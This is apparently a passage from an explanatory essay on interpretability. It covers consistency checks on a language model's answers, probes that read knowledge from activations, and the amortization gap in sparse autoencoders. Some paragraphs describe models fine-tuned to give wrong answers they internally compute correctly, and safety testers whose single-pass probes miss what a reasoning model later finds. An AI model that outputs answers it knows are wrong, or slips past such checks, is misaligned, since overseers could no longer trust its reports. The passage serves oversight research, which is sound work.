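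An ordinary language model has no separate decoder to fix a posterior, but a limited version of the idea survives, because researchers can check the model's answers against one another. Suppose a single pass gives a probability of 0.99 that Spielberg directed *Jaws* and 0.98 that Spielberg was born in 1946. If both are true, the director of *Jaws* was born in 1946, so consistent probabilities would make that at least 0.97. If the model gives it only 0.30, the divergence from any consistent target is at least

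0.3 log(0.3/0.97) + 0.7 log(0.7/0.03) ≈ 1.85 nats

This gives a lower bound on the gap without requiring the exact target. It also partly avoids logical omniscience. If a conclusion depends on 50 facts and the model gives each a probability of 0.98, the conclusion's guaranteed minimum probability falls to zero, so the stored facts no longer imply it in this sense. The minimum does not fall this way for arithmetic, because a model may give the rules probabilities close to 1.

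The calculation can't show which answer is wrong, because the same weights produce all three probabilities. For example, a model might give Spielberg's birth year as 1947 but have been trained on a sentence about "the director of *Jaws*, born in 1946". Its two-hop answer would then be right even though the answer implied by its single facts would be wrong.

In the original example, the model's answers about single facts imply 1946. Its single pass does not infer the year, but one sentence of reasoning is enough to reach it. Stating all three points is more informative than simply calling the year known or unknown, which would leave one of them out.

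### What a probe can find in one pass

Researchers often look for knowledge in a network by training a probe, a small classifier that reads a fact from the network's internal activity. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* tested probes on models fine-tuned to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. Linear probes, which use only a weighted sum of the activity, usually recovered the right answer even though the model gave a wrong one, especially in the middle layers. These models had presumably worked out the right answer and then output something else.

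A pass that misses a conclusion is different, because the answer may not be represented in it. On the *Jaws* question, a probe might detect Spielberg but not 1946. Similarly, the experiments on two-hop questions and on sums of recalled numbers found that the intermediate results could still be read from many passes that gave a wrong answer.

A negative result therefore supports only the claim that the activity in this pass does not contain the answer in a form this probe can detect. It does not show that the model can't reach the answer, since the same weights produce 1946 one sentence later. Suppose safety testers probe a system for signs that it has noticed a security flaw, find none in a single pass, and approve the system. It may still find the flaw in use if it can write thousands of tokens of reasoning.

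Christiano and colleagues discuss a related case, a predictor with a "cognitive scratchspace" such as pen and paper. They point out that latent knowledge could then arise in two places: the inner model that decides what to write, and the algorithm it carries out on the page. Testers would at least need to let a reasoning model reason for as long as it will in use, and to apply their probes throughout the trace.

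A positive result can also mislead, because the probe may have computed the answer itself. The network's activity on the *Jaws* question contains information about the film's title, so a powerful probe could learn from its training examples which year goes with which film. Researchers would have to leave all of Spielberg's films out of those examples, not just *Jaws*, because the probe could use the others to learn to turn "Spielberg" into 1946, which is the second lookup. A simpler probe is less likely to compute the answer itself, but more likely to miss an answer that the network represents in a complicated way.

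### The amortization gap in sparse autoencoders

Unlike a probe, which tests for one fact that researchers choose in advance, a sparse autoencoder is trained to find whatever features are present. It treats a network's activity as a sum of a few feature directions, each multiplied by a strength. The directions come from a dictionary with more features than the activity has dimensions. The encoder estimates the strengths in one step, by taking a weighted sum of the activity for each feature and setting negative results to zero. Sparse coding, a slower alternative, searches for the best strengths separately for each input.

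O'Neill and colleagues proved that this encoder can't close its amortization gap, and a small case shows why. Three features are represented in two dimensions as arrows of equal length pointing 120 degrees apart. At most two are active at once and no strength is negative, so the activity determines the strengths uniquely. An encoder that compares the activity with each arrow correctly outputs 1, 0, 0 when only the first feature is active, at strength 1. When the first two features are both active at strength 1, it outputs 0.5, 0.5, 0 instead of 1, 1, 0.

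Doubling the weights would fix the pair, but the encoder would then read a lone feature as 2. No other weights work either. To get both lone features and pairs right, the weighted sum for the first feature has to be 1 on the first arrow and exactly 0 on the other two. But the three arrows add up to zero, so any weighted sum that is 0 on two of them is also 0 on the third. The general proof relies on the same conflict, since the encoder would need as many independent readings as there are features, and the activity has fewer dimensions than features.

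The theorem covers only exact recovery of every permitted combination of features by a one-layer encoder. O'Neill and colleagues note that earlier work found such encoders can succeed with high probability on random combinations if their weights start close enough to the right ones. Encoders that have more layers or that refine their answer repeatedly can also come close to the best answer.

They measured the size of the problem on artificial data with 16 features, 3 of them active at a time, in 8 dimensions. They scored each method by the average correlation between the true and recovered strengths. In the cleanest test, every method had the correct dictionary, so the methods could differ only in how well they recovered the strengths. An encoder with a hidden layer scored nearly 10% higher than the standard one, and a search that started from the standard encoder's output scored highest.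 In a related test that trained encoders directly on the true strengths, the standard encoder's disadvantage was slightly larger with 1,000 features in 200 dimensions.

The results on a real language model are harder to interpret. O'Neill and colleagues trained three methods on activity from layer 9 of GPT-2 Small, each with a dictionary of 16,896 features. For 500 features per method, one copy of GPT-4o wrote an explanation of each feature, and a second copy used the explanation to predict where the feature would be active. The median prediction score was 0.83 for the encoder with a hidden layer and about 0.6 for both the standard encoder and the per-input search. The search also reconstructed the activity least accurately, which O'Neill and colleagues attribute to poor tuning.

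This experiment suggests that a stronger encoder doesn't necessarily produce features that are harder to understand. Some researchers had also preferred simple encoders because they worried that a stronger one might extract features the language model doesn't use. An interpretability score doesn't measure this, since a feature can be easy to describe and still play no part in the model's computation. The experiment also doesn't measure an amortization gap, because each method learned its own dictionary and the search never came close to the best answer.

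*The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) defines a sparse autoencoder in terms of amortized inference, with an amortization gap that is zero only when the encoder is expressive enough and trained well enough.

Someone who uses a sparse autoencoder to study the *Jaws* question therefore faces two gaps. The language model's pass may have identified Spielberg while the sparse autoencoder's encoder missed the feature. Searching for better feature strengths with the dictionary fixed could recover it. But if the pass never computed the birth year, the language model itself has to run further to compute it, because no search over feature strengths could recover it.
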